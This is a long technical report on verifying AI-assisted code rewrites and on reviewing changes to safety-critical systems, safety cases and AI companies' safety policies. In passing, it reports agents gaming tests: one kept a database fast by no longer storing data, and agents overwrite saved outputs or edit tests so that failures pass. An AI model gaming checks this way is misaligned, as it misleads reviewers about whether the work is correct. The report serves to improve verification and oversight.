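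Danjou suggests splitting a port like Bun's into a stack of pull requests, each building on the one before. The agents had followed 52 workflows, and each could have had its own review and commit on the main branch. Danjou's company, Mergify, sells a tool for this, though he names free alternatives. His plan would have put the first phase on the main branch on the second day, when none of the new code worked. Reviewers would have had smaller pieces, but most could not have been tested or released separately.

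Written decisions may be more useful to keep than intermediate code. A *decision record* is a short document that gives a choice, the reasons for it and the alternatives the team rejected. Bun's deleted table of lifetimes was close to a decision record. Each of its 2,253 rows classified one pointer (a reference to a place in memory) and cited evidence. Someone tracing a memory error could have used it to see why the agents thought a piece of memory belonged to one part of the program rather than another. michaellady recommends keeping such files and crossing out items as the team resolves them. Old notes can mislead readers once the code has changed, but dating each note and giving the version number of the code it describes would largely prevent that.

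### Storing the prompts

When a developer works with an agent, their conversation often contains the reasons for a change. Several tools now link lines of code to that conversation. In *Tracybot*, Albu, Rosa and colleagues (2026) compare three of these tools with their own.

| Tool | What each line links to | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Git AI | A whole session with an agent | A summary of the prompts |
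| Cursor Blame | A whole session with an agent | A summary of the session |
| PromptTrace | A single prompt | The prompt and the change it produced |
| Tracybot | The planning prompts and the one that changed the code | The full conversation and earlier changes to the line |

A reader may learn very little from a single prompt. If the agent proposes three designs and the developer answers "go with the first option", the reasons are in the earlier messages. For two of the three agents it supports, Tracybot therefore includes up to five earlier prompts that changed no files. It can also turn the conversation into a decision record, but the developer has to write the reasons and consequences.

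Tracybot links the conversations to commits through Git notes, short texts that Git stores separately from the commits. When a developer rewrites a commit on their own computer, the tool moves the note to the new version. A squash merge on GitHub happens on GitHub's servers, where the tool's local scripts don't run, so the notes would probably stay attached to the original commits, which the merge leaves out.

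In a survey of 24 people, 21 found the grouped prompts a fairly clear way to represent a developer's intent. They had seen only screenshots, and 19 of them had at most two years' professional experience, so nobody yet knows whether the tool helps a team maintain a program.

A company can store the full revision history cheaply, but nobody will read it all. *TraceCoder* (2026) describes an agent that records why each line exists, and its history took up 5.57 times as much space as the code. At that ratio, the history for a million lines of 40 characters would take up about 220 MB. Bun's agents wrote 690 million tokens, or roughly 3 GB of text at four characters per token.

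Privacy is a harder problem. A conversation may contain passwords, customers' data or an employee's doubts about a colleague's work. Tracybot shares the conversations behind committed code, though not files that the developer never commits. Some survey participants feared that companies would use the records to monitor developers. Albu and colleagues list rules for access as future work.

Summaries of session logs would save reading time and hide some private details, but *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) reports that AI-written summaries shortened or obscured how the agent had made its decisions. The full log therefore has to remain available. Running the same prompts again may also produce different code, so a team has to store both the prompts and the result.

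Developers interviewed for *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026) disagreed about whether a history of AI interactions would affect their code reviews, but they more consistently wanted to know which code in their own projects came from AI. Since an agent's account of its work can persuade a reviewer to accept errors, a sensible compromise is to judge the change first and read the conversation with the agent afterwards.

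### What an auditor needs

In some fields the law requires a record of changes. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates electronic records in areas such as drug trials and manufacturing. Its rule 21 CFR 11.10(e) requires a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trail of each action that creates, modifies or deletes a record. Under the rule, changes "shall not obscure previously recorded information." The organisation must keep the trail for at least as long as the record and let the agency inspect it.

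The rule does not apply to a project like Bun, but it's a useful standard for comparison. An ordinary Git commit obscures nothing, because the previous version remains available. A squash merge keeps the versions from before and after the work, but drops everything in between. That would break the rule only if the intermediate versions count as records rather than drafts.

Git alone would not meet the rule's requirement for a secure, time-stamped trail. Git calculates each commit's identifier from its contents and the previous commit's identifier, so changing an old commit changes every later identifier. Someone can detect the change by comparing a recent identifier they have kept, but may not notice it otherwise. Commit dates come from the developer's computer, whose clock can be set to any time. An organisation therefore has to block the rewriting of shared history and keep a separate server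 log that developers can't edit.

NQA-1, an American quality standard for nuclear facilities, requires someone other than the originator to verify the work. For software under this standard, *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* treats the person directing an AI agent as the author, however much of the code the agent wrote, so a different person has to check it. On that reading, a second AI session started by the same person would not count as independent verification.

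A signed build record identifies the version of the source code a program was built from and the system that built it. Its cryptographic signature lets users detect tampering. SLSA, an industry framework for securing software, defines a widely used format for these records. Such a record could show that a copy of Bun was built from the squash commit, but not why any line in that commit exists or whether the line is correct. Debian's faulty OpenSSL packages also had valid signatures.

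## How can rewritten code be checked against the original?

Developers have to run or analyse both versions to find out whether rewritten code still behaves like the original. The methods range from rerunning the old tests, which may take minutes, to proving mathematically that both versions behave the same on every possible input. Stronger methods generally take more work, and each misses some kinds of error, so careful teams use several.

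### Testing the tests

Checking can start with the original program's tests, but many of them call internal functions that the new program may not have. Anthropic advises having Claude identify the tests that use the program only from outside and rewrite them to run on either version. Separate agents then check that the rewriting has not weakened any test.

With a good test suite, agents can do much of the remaining work by trial and error. Two Rust versions of curl, a widely used C program for transferring data over the internet, appeared in 2026, and the makers of one reported spending $8,600. Curl has thousands of test cases, and its creator, Stenberg (2026), is not surprised by the rewrites. In *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, he writes that an AI only has to convert the C code and "then polish until the tests work". If some tests keep failing, developers may have to finish the job. This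 took them 4.5 hours on average with the translation tool Rustine, according to *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025).

An agent that revises code until the tests pass can drop anything the tests don't check. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, recalls an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the database still passed its tests.

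Developers can look for such gaps with *mutation testing*. They deliberately make one small error in the program at a time and run the test suite on each broken version. If the suite still passes, it cannot detect that error. The table shows three such changes to the original sensor function, which averages readings and skips missing ones.

| Deliberate change | Result for 4, missing, 2 (should be 3) | Result for 4, missing, 0, 2 (should be 2) |
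|---|---|---|
| Start the count at 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Replace the total with each reading instead of adding to it | 1 | 0.67 |
| Skip zeros as well as missing readings | 3 | 3 |

A suite with only the three-item test detects two of the changes but misses the skipped zeros, which the test with a zero detects.

Software can automatically generate thousands of altered versions of a program. Some behave exactly like the original, and people have to identify these by hand. Standard tools mostly swap operators and constants, so a team porting a program should add mistakes that the new language makes likely. For example, the team could round −7 / 2 the other way, or delete the code inside an assertion, which is the error that broke live updates in Bun.

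### Recording what the program does now

Old programs often have few tests or none. Before changing such a program, developers can run it on a large set of inputs and save the outputs, then check that the new version produces the same ones. Programmers call these checks *characterisation tests*. For the sensor function, a developer could feed in last year's logs and save every average. Developers don't have to work out the correct outputs themselves, and they can still make the comparison after the old program or its hardware is gone.

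The recording covers only the inputs someone chose. It may contain details that change on every run, such as the time of day, which developers have to remove before comparing. The larger danger is that an agent can make every failing test pass by running a command, available in many testing tools, that replaces all the saved outputs with the new ones. Any regression is then saved as the expected output. A team can prevent this by keeping the recording where agents can't change it.

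### Comparing the two programs directly

If the original still runs, developers can use *differential testing*, which means giving both versions the same inputs and comparing their outputs. How much this detects depends on which inputs they use and which outputs they compare.

Kling's *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (2026) describes an unusually strict comparison. Andreas Kling, who founded the Ladybird web browser, used coding agents to port part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. He chose what to port and in what order, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts. The port was about 25,000 lines long and took two weeks. He would have expected it to take several months by hand.

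The part Kling ported reads a script, builds a tree of its structure, and turns the tree into bytecode, the simple instructions that the rest of the engine carries out. He required the Rust version's output to match the C++ version's byte for byte. This is stricter than comparing the results of running scripts, because different bytecode may produce the same result on one run but not on another. Since the port left the rest of the engine alone, a script with identical bytecode should do the same thing under either version. Kling also found no regressions in the 52,898 tests of test262, JavaScript's standard test suite, or in Ladybird's own 12,461 tests. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, says that the quality of test262 and the existence of a trusted original make such a port much less risky.

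Because the Rust code must produce exactly the same bytecode as the C++ code, it imitates details that nobody needs, such as the way the C++ code assigns temporary storage. Kling plans to simplify the Rust code once the team is comfortable retiring the C++ version. After that, a difference in bytecode may be an improvement, so the team will need other evidence that scripts still behave the same.

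Mike Krieger could not have compared his port this way, because he redesigned his Python program in TypeScript instead of translating it file by file, and the two versions had only their outputs in common. He treated every change in behaviour across his seven scenarios as a bug and gave each failing scenario its own repair agent. A final check compared the output of every command with the Python original's. Seven scenarios can reveal errors only on the code paths they run, and according to Anthropic, the larger tests that Claude ran overnight caught "paper cuts no scenario list would have predicted".

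Even a correct port of scientific software may give slightly different numbers. Computers round decimals, so the order of addition can change the result. In most languages, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, and therefore in a different order from an ordinary processor. Developers have to allow some tolerance when they compare results, so they can miss real errors smaller than that tolerance.

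*Towards Certificate-Driven Software Porting* (Jha, Ghosh and Ganesh, 2026) describes a system that moved two functions of Geant4, a particle-simulation toolkit, to graphics processors. The system checked the new code with numerical comparisons, formal checks, safety tests for the graphics code, and tests of whether the physics still held. A physics test might check whether energy is conserved, and so reveal many small errors in the same direction. The system also turned failures into restrictions on later attempts, which raised the share of versions that passed the required checks from 55% to 90%. The two new functions ran about 14 and 24 times as fast as the originals.

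### Differential fuzzing

*Differential fuzzing* runs both versions on the same generated inputs and compares the results. It suits code that reads files from untrusted sources, because unusual and damaged inputs matter most there.

*Scaling Memory Safety* describes how Google used AI to rewrite giflib, a C library for GIF images, in Rust to protect against memory errors. According to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026), the rewrite preserved the library's compatibility and speed, but the AI's translations needed continuing human oversight.

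*Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) demonstrates the method step by step on a parser in the Linux kernel. When someone plugs in a USB camera, this parser reads the camera's description of its video formats. The parser has had two serious memory flaws, one from 2008 and one from 2024, and attackers used the newer one to unlock phones.

Klaus and her colleagues at the company Runtime Verification copied the C parser out of the kernel unchanged and rewrote it in Rust, with AI help at every step. Their fuzzer compared the two parsers' results field by field. After they fixed one porting mistake, 54,019 runs produced no differences. The runs covered 93% of the parser's *edges*, the possible jumps from one block of code to the next.

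To check whether the fuzzing set-up could detect the kind of flaw they cared about, they put the 2024 flaw back into both versions. On the same input, the C version wrote outside its memory, which a checking tool reported, and the Rust version stopped safely. Mutation testing checks a test suite in a similar way, by deliberately adding faults to the code to see whether the tests catch them.

One difference arose from how the researchers had compiled the original kernel code. The kernel's developers use a compiler setting that defines what happens when a calculation exceeds the largest number a variable can hold. The researchers had left it out, and the difference disappeared when they compiled with the kernel's settings. A rewrite needs to be checked against an original built exactly as its users build it.

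Fuzzing also misses errors that a reader of the code might find. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two tools that Google uses to look for security flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Over six months, an AI system that reads code found 45 flaws and a fuzzer found 37, with an overlap of 25%. Separate experiments put the possible overlap at about 60%. Both tools were looking for flaws in one program, not differences between two, but the limited overlap is a good reason to have a person or an AI system read a port as well as fuzz it.

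### How much a clean run proves

Suppose that the old and new versions differ on a share *p* of all inputs. If someone tries *n* inputs, drawn independently at random, the chance that none of them reveals a difference is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that a clean run leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n* for large *n*.

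After 100,000 inputs without a difference, *p* is therefore below about 3 in 100,000, or 0.003%. If the true rate were higher, a run this long would have less than a 5% chance of showing no difference. Seven random inputs would rule out only rates above 35%. Krieger's seven scenarios were more useful than random ones because he chose them for their importance, but the formula doesn't apply to them.

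An error rate of 0.003% can still be too high. At that rate, a service that answers a billion requests a day could give 30,000 wrong answers daily. Running 100,000 test cases without an error would not rule out this rate, and the service could have an even chance or better of passing shorter tests.

The bound also holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Suppose that a developer compares the two versions of the sensor function on 100,000 lists of ten random decimals between −40 and 60. A random decimal is almost never exactly zero, so the faulty version that skips zeros agrees with the original every time. The real sensor, however, reports whole degrees. If all 101 values are equally likely, the chance that a list contains at least one zero is

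1 − (100/101)¹⁰ ≈ 9%.

The developer has correctly shown that the versions differ on fewer than 0.003% of lists of random decimals, but they differ on nearly 10% of lists in actual use.

Testing can miss a dangerous input even if the test inputs have the right distribution. For example, a port might go wrong for only one value of a 32-bit number, which has about 4.3 billion possible values. A run of 100,000 random values has a 0.002% chance of including that value, and you would need about 13 billion for a 95% chance. The true rate of difference is far below 0.003%, but that doesn't protect against an attacker who knows the value and sends it every time.

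Many fuzzers, including those that measure coverage, keep any input that reaches new code and vary it further, so they can reach rare code much sooner than random testing would. But their inputs aren't independent random draws, so the 54,019 clean runs on the Linux parser don't establish a disagreement rate below 3/54,019. The runs do show that the two versions agreed at least once on nearly every path segment, which is probably more useful than a bound on the rate for a parser under attack.

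### Running both versions on real traffic

Running both versions in real use tests them on the mix of inputs the code will actually handle. Kling browsed the web with both versions of Ladybird's JavaScript code running in lockstep, and checked that they produced identical output for every script. A company can do the same on a server by sending a copy of each request to the new version. Users receive only the old version's answers, and engineers study any differences between the two versions' answers.

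When both versions run on the same inputs, the new one must not repeat actions such as charging a customer's card. Engineers therefore replace those actions with harmless stand-ins, which leaves the real ones untested. Some outputs also differ without any error, for example because they contain a time stamp. Comparing the outputs of two copies of the old version shows how many differences to expect when the code hasn't changed.

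After that, a team can release the new version in stages, first to perhaps 1% of users and then to more. If a service receives a million requests a day and a regression breaks one in 10,000, the new version handles 10,000 requests a day at the 1% stage. It fails on one of them on average, and on 37% of days it doesn't fail at all. The team would have to wait three days for a 95% chance of at least one failure, and somebody would still have to notice it. A crash sets off an alarm, but a slightly wrong average may not, because during a staged release there is usually no second answer to compare it with.

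A staged release limits the damage if the team can *roll back*, or return everyone to the old version. This works only if the old version still runs and can read the data the new one has written, so teams often keep the data format unchanged until they have retired the old program. Bun's Rust version had a staged release of a kind, since it ran inside Claude Code for two months before the stable version came out.

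Some code runs too rarely for this to help. An error in the code that prepares year-end accounts won't show up in March, and normal traffic may contain no attacks to test the code that handles them.

### Proving that two programs agree

A proof can cover inputs that no test would include. Several tools provide part of this coverage by treating a program's inputs as unknowns and working out what the original and the rewrite would do with them. *RustAssure* (2025) does this for C programs that AI has translated into Rust. Another tool, VERT, checks at most 14 rounds of each loop, so it can miss an error that first appears in the fifteenth.

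Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, remove such limits. Their tool, R2C2, tries to prove that the Rust program *refines* the C program, which means that everything the Rust program can do is something the C program could also have done:

behaviours(Rust) ⊆ behaviours(C).

The two sets need not be equal, because some mistakes in C, such as overflowing a signed integer, cause *undefined behaviour*. The rules of C allow anything to happen after such a mistake, so the Rust program may do anything in those cases, including stopping with an error.

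C and Rust store data differently, so R2C2 first compiles both programs into LLVM IR, an intermediate language that C and Rust compilers can both produce. An AI agent then writes a proof for Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean. The agent can't change the theorem it has to prove.

Kim and colleagues had a model translate 519 small C programs into Rust and used R2C2 to check the translations against the originals. It proved 486 translations correct and failed on seven because they used features it doesn't support. For each of the remaining 26, it produced an input on which the C and Rust programs appeared to differ. Three of these were real errors, and 23 were false alarms in which the C program's behaviour was undefined but the compiler had given it a definite meaning.

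Testing would almost certainly have missed one of the real errors. The C program stores a string's length in a 32-bit number, which is too small for very long strings. If the string has 2³² + 3 characters, the program computes a length of 3 and reads only the first three characters. The Rust translation computes the same wrong length but goes on to read the whole string, runs past the end of its array and stops. A random test would never generate this string because it takes up about four gigabytes. The other two real errors appear only when the computer runs out of memory.

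The older tools did much worse on the same translations. VERT approved 158 and reached no result for 229. It also falsely reported differences in 120 translations that R2C2 proved correct, in more than half of those cases because VERT had supplied invalid inputs.

R2C2's proofs took an average of 23.3 minutes and $2.91 per program, and half of the programs cost $1.09 or less. The most expensive, with three nested loops, cost $44.31. The programs averaged only 13 lines, so the proofs cost about 22 cents a line, somewhat more than the 17 cents a line that Bun's port cost to write. The researchers also tried R2C2 on a real image-compression library of 312 lines. Proving its two main functions took 12.6 and 7.0 hours, about twice as long per line as the small programs took.

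People still had to decide which inputs each function should accept, for example only non-empty lists. The proofs also rely on R2C2's descriptions of the standard library functions, and they don't cover speed or memory use. Programs that do several things at once are harder still, and Galois is building a tool for them, described in its *CRISP & CLEAR*. *Heimdall* (2026) proves equivalence for a narrower group, small programs that run inside the Linux kernel, because tests can miss silent differences that they don't trigger.

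Proving that the new program never makes a certain kind of mistake is less ambitious than proving that it agrees with the original, but can still be useful. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that Claude turned existing fuzz tests into formal statements and proved that no input of up to 64 MB makes the tested code fail. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, and while producing them Claude found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed.

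Klaus and her colleagues took the same approach after fuzzing the Linux parser. The 2024 flaw arose because the parser counted too few items, reserved too little memory and then wrote past the end of it, so the team proved in Lean that the Rust version never counts too few. An AI prover found a counterexample to their first version of this statement, which had seemed obviously true. A running total could overflow, and they had to add a limit on the inputs. They have not finished the larger proof that the parser accepts every well-formed description without stopping.

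### When the original is wrong

All of these comparisons treat the original as correct, so a port that copies a fault passes and one that fixes it fails. For example, the original sensor function divides by zero and crashes if every reading is missing. A characterisation test would record that crash as the expected result.

The Linux parser had a fault of this kind. It calculates a video frame's size in bytes by multiplying the bits per pixel by the width and height and dividing by 8, but it uses 32-bit numbers, which are too small for some products. For a frame of 16,384 by 16,384 pixels with 16 bits each, the product is exactly 2³², which a 32-bit number stores as 0. The kernel then records a frame size of zero instead of 512 MB. The Rust version did the same, so the fuzzer reported no difference.

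Klaus and her colleagues noticed the fault only because they had compiled the C code with the wrong setting, which made the two versions give different results for this calculation. With the right setting, both would have given the same wrong result. The fault doesn't let an attacker overwrite memory, but it can stop the camera from working and halt some systems. Someone else had reported it ten days earlier. The researchers reviewed that person's patch and found that it still allowed a frame size of zero in one case.

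Rewriting code in another programming language removes some of the original's faults but leaves others. *SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) found that some kinds of security flaw in C programs survived translation into Rust. Ubuntu, a version of Linux, now uses Rust versions of basic commands, such as the one for copying files. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) counts 44 security advisories for these tools, none about memory errors. Logic errors remain, and Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that they rarely cause the kinds of failure that automated tools detect.

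To find inherited faults, developers need a reference other than the original program. For a JavaScript engine, they can use test262, a test suite based on the language's standard. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. Where there is no standard, developers can test a property that any correct version must have. Lorica describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original. That property alone is not enough, since a program that left every file unchanged would also have it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, choosing what to prove becomes the hard part.

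If a team fixes an old fault during a port, the comparison becomes harder to read, because an intended difference looks the same as a regression. Users may also rely on the faulty behaviour. Kling put compatibility with the C++ version first and wrote that "Correctness is a close second." For most faults, it is simplest to copy the fault, record it, and fix it after the port in a separate change with its own test. A security flaw shouldn't wait that long. The team can fix it in the original first and then port the corrected version, so that the two programs still agree. Where the new version had to differ, Klaus and her colleagues marked and documented each departure in the code, so a reviewer who found an unmarked difference would know it was unintended.

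## How should changes to safety-relevant documents and systems be checked?

Safety engineers had rules for changing software long before AI could rewrite it. They have to show that a changed system is still safe enough for its intended use, and comparing the old and new code can only partly show this. They begin with *impact analysis*, working out which claims, requirements, tests and components a change could affect. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, requires this analysis when a modification affects an earlier stage of development. *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (2016) quotes the standard's requirement that the analysis determine which software modules the change affects and which earlier safety activities the developers have to repeat. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, also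 includes impact analysis in its change management rules.

Impact analysis depends on *traceability*, the links from each hazard to the requirement that controls it, the code that meets the requirement and the test that checks the code. The table shows these links for one hazard in a hypothetical infusion pump, a machine that feeds a drug into a patient's vein.

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A blocked tube goes unnoticed, and the patient gets too little of the drug. |
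| Requirement | At every permitted flow rate, the pump sounds an alarm within 5 minutes of a blockage. |
| Code | The alarm sounds when the pressure in the tube has risen by 40 kPa. |
| Test | Block the tube at 60 mL per hour and time the alarm. |

Suppose nurses complain about false alarms, and a developer raises the limit from 40 to 60 kPa. The tube expands to hold an extra 0.01 mL for each kPa, so the pump now pushes in 0.6 mL before the alarm sounds, instead of 0.4 mL. At 60 mL per hour, this takes 36 seconds instead of 24, and the test still passes. At the lowest permitted rate, 6 mL per hour, it takes 6 minutes instead of 4, which breaks the requirement. The diff shows only one changed number. A reviewer who follows the links from that number to the requirement has to consider every flow rate, and will notice that the test covers only one.

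### What regulators ask for

Aircraft software usually follows the standard DO-178C. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) lists what an impact analysis for such software should cover, including requirements, design, code, hardware, configuration data and development tools. Developers should consider the items that the change affects as well as those they modified. In the pump example, the affected items would include the alarm requirement, whose text stayed the same.

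Some companies use a form to assess changes. *Software Engineers' Information Seeking Behavior in Change Impact Analysis* (2017) describes a maker of industrial control systems whose engineers answer a fixed set of questions about each change, such as whether the problem is safety-critical and which library items the change affects. An outside assessor later receives the answers as part of the evidence that the system is safe.

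The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most detailed advice on rewrites. Many medical devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. When the manufacturer later changes the software, it has to decide whether it needs a new 510(k). Under the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), a change that only improves security, or only brings the software back to its cleared specification, usually needs no more than a documented analysis. The manufacturer probably needs a new 510(k) if the change

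- creates or alters a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control,
- requires new or altered protection against serious harm, or
- could significantly affect how well the device does its medical job.

In a hypothetical FDA example similar to the pump case, a surgical robot stops moving when two position sensors disagree by more than a set amount. The manufacturer widens the limit to reduce false stops, and its own analysis finds the new limit safe. The manufacturer must still submit a new 510(k) because the change alters a protection against serious harm.

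If the risk assessment finds that a change could significantly affect safety, the manufacturer has to submit a new 510(k) to the FDA, even if the change passes every test. The FDA notes that software failures tend to be systematic, which makes their probability hard to estimate with ordinary statistics. Where nobody can estimate the overall probability of harm, it advises judging the risk by severity alone.

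Manufacturers also have to review and approve design changes and record the approvals. The quality rules that require this have changed since 2017. In a note at the front of its companion guidance, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), the FDA advises manufacturers to check the current version of the rules, though it considers the new requirements substantially similar to the old ones.

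### Rewrites under rules made for smaller changes

Under the FDA's guidance, a full rewrite of medical device software gets more scrutiny than a small change, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Moving a program from C to C++ may not need a new 510(k) submission if the languages' similar syntax keeps the rewriting small, but a move that also reorganises the program around objects probably does. A complete rewrite of a core algorithm may also need one, even if the performance claims and risks stay the same, because it could affect performance indirectly. AI could greatly reduce the cost of writing new device software, but the cost of the submission would remain.

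However, impact analysis no longer saves work after a full rewrite. If a bug fix affects 3 of a system's 300 requirements, engineers can concentrate on those 3. After a full rewrite, developers answering the question in IEC 61508 about which modules the change affects have to list every module, and they have to repeat most of the verification.

Frequent changes also make manual safety review impractical. *Towards the adoption of model-based engineering for the development of safety-critical systems* (2021) describes industrial practice in which engineers maintain the links between design and safety analysis by hand. After each modification, they review all the fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine to cause an accident) and all the tables that list how components can fail. A team can do this a few times a year, but not every day, which is how often an agent might propose a change.

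The FDA's guidance deals with the gradual build-up of small changes by having the manufacturer compare each new version with the device in its last cleared 510(k), not with the previous version. If an agent raises the pump's alarm limit by 2 kPa in each of six updates, each update delays the alarm by only 12 seconds at the lowest flow rate, which looks harmless next to the previous version. After the sixth update, the delay is 5 minutes 12 seconds, and the pump no longer meets its requirement. A comparison with the cleared version shows the full increase of 72 seconds.

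The FDA also treats major changes to test scripts as a possible sign that the software has changed significantly, and advises manufacturers to find out why the scripts needed updating. It wrote this provision for other reasons, but the same question is worth asking about AI revisions, because agents sometimes edit tests to make them pass.

The FAA and FDA documents date from 2017, before AI models could write such software, but some provisions also apply to AI-written software. The FAA lists new versions of development tools among the changes to analyse, so a team might have to assess a switch to a newer coding model. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* lets developers rely on existing development processes if, among other conditions, they have already used them for a certified product whose software was at least as critical. A process built around AI agents would have no such record when first used.

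Official statements about AI's role are general. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, by NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025), quotes the FAA's roadmap for AI safety as noting that AI could also generate the documents that support certification. That statement does not tell developers how to check those documents. Some researchers read the nuclear standard NQA-1 more specifically, so that the person directing an AI agent counts as the author of its code, but this is their interpretation, not a regulator's.

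### Keeping a safety case up to date

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks a broad claim, such as "the pump is safe for hospital use", into narrower claims until each one rests on evidence such as a test result or an analysis. A change to the system can invalidate that evidence even if the text of the argument stays the same.

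Developers have traditionally checked by hand whether a system change has damaged the safety case. According to *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014), they determine whether the evidence still supports each claim, check that the argument covers any new safety requirements, and review its logic. The paper proposes software that automatically highlights some of the effects of a change.

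*Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) describes GSN-IA, an algorithm for the same purpose. Its inputs are the old and new models of the system, a record of the differences, the safety case and the links between the case and the system. It follows direct links and longer chains of dependencies to find the affected parts of the safety case, marks those for revision or rechecking, and marks the rest for reuse. In the pump example, a new alarm limit would directly affect the claim about the alarm's timing, and through it the claim that the whole pump is safe. The algorithm can follow only recorded links, and people still have to judge whether a marked claim holds.

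Systems that contain AI models change so often that their safety cases need constant updating. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes that each claim state which version of the system it covers, and that evidence carry a date and links to earlier versions. It also includes arguments that a new version is as safe as the one before. If these arguments are used alone, small losses can add up, as with the pump's 2 kPa steps. For example, if each update may lower a safety score by one percentage point, twenty updates may lower it by twenty. Comparing each version with a fixed baseline, like the last cleared device in the FDA's guidance, would prevent this.

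When updates are frequent, people can't redo all the safety evidence by hand. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) therefore proposes letting software regenerate the evidence for low-impact claims and reserving manual work for high-stakes ones. This makes sense if the claims are sorted correctly, but a claim may look minor until someone finds out how many others depend on it.

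### AI-drafted safety cases

Researchers have tested AI mainly on writing new safety cases. A report from the German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2025) describes a system that drafted safety cases for parts of an autonomous vehicle. The drafts matched the safety analysis and system descriptions that the model received well. People had first divided the vehicle into manageable parts, and the report warns that larger projects might reveal inaccuracies and inconsistencies.

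In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang wrote a safety case by hand for the part of a self-driving system that predicts how other road users will move, then had a language model recreate it. They recommend combining human expertise with AI. They left out the third phase of the method they followed, which covers the effects of later changes, because they lacked the driving and simulation data. Neither study therefore shows how well a model updates a safety case after the system changes.

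Graydon and Lehman found 14 works on using language models for safety arguments, eight of which tried to measure how well the models performed. In one, a model looked for objections to 58 propositions in a safety argument about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. It fully matched more than half of the objections that people had already found. This match rate is the closest figure to an error rate in their survey, but it's a poor measure. The argument was public before the model's training ended, so the model may have been repeating what it had read. The model may also have raised good objections that people had missed, which the match rate wouldn't count.

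Graydon and Lehman concluded that none of the studies had demonstrated that the method works. They also doubt that it would save much effort, because most of the work in a safety argument is thinking rather than typing. Models have improved a great deal since May 2025, so this conclusion is weak evidence about what current models can do. The complaint about small, public examples still applies. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers on AI in safety engineering, up to May 2026, and found that many still relied on such examples. Most of the studies also worked from a fixed description of the system, so they provide little evidence about updates.

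A more promising use is to have a model attack the argument, because a false objection wastes an expert's time, while a wrongly approved claim can leave a hazard uncontrolled. Safety engineers call an objection that would undermine a claim a *defeater*. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) points out that in earlier work two experts had to review the generated defeaters by hand, which would take too much effort for a system that keeps changing. The paper tries scoring the defeaters automatically on two safety cases.

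Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, suggests that some people produce good safety cases because they struggle with them, and that the struggle helps them inform whoever has to decide. This resembles Naur's view that programmers build a theory of a program by writing it. If a model writes the safety case, the engineers may end up with a better document but know less about the system.

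### Changes to AI companies' safety policies

AI companies publish safety policies, which say what they will do if their models become dangerous, and risk reports, which assess their current models. Nothing indicates that AI made any of the changes described here. These changes show how hard it can be to follow a revision even when people write it and publish the result.

Anthropic lists nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, with short summaries of most changes. It also links a *redline*, a copy with the changes marked, for five of the versions. The list has no redline for version 3.0, which the company calls a "comprehensive rewrite". Readers of that version needed a list of the old commitments showing whether each was kept, changed or dropped, since a redline would have marked nearly every line and helped little.

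The log is more useful for smaller revisions, where it separates clarifications from changes in substance. Version 3.1 clarified a threshold for AI that doubles the rate of progress, because readers could have read it as doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.4 openly changed a requirement, so that Anthropic must now share its full risk reports with at least 200 employees rather than with all staff who have regular clearance.

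The label "minor" is less reliable. Anthropic called version 2.2, from May 2025, a minor revision. It changed only one footnote, but the change removed a group of possible attackers from the scope of the company's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", whereas the new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

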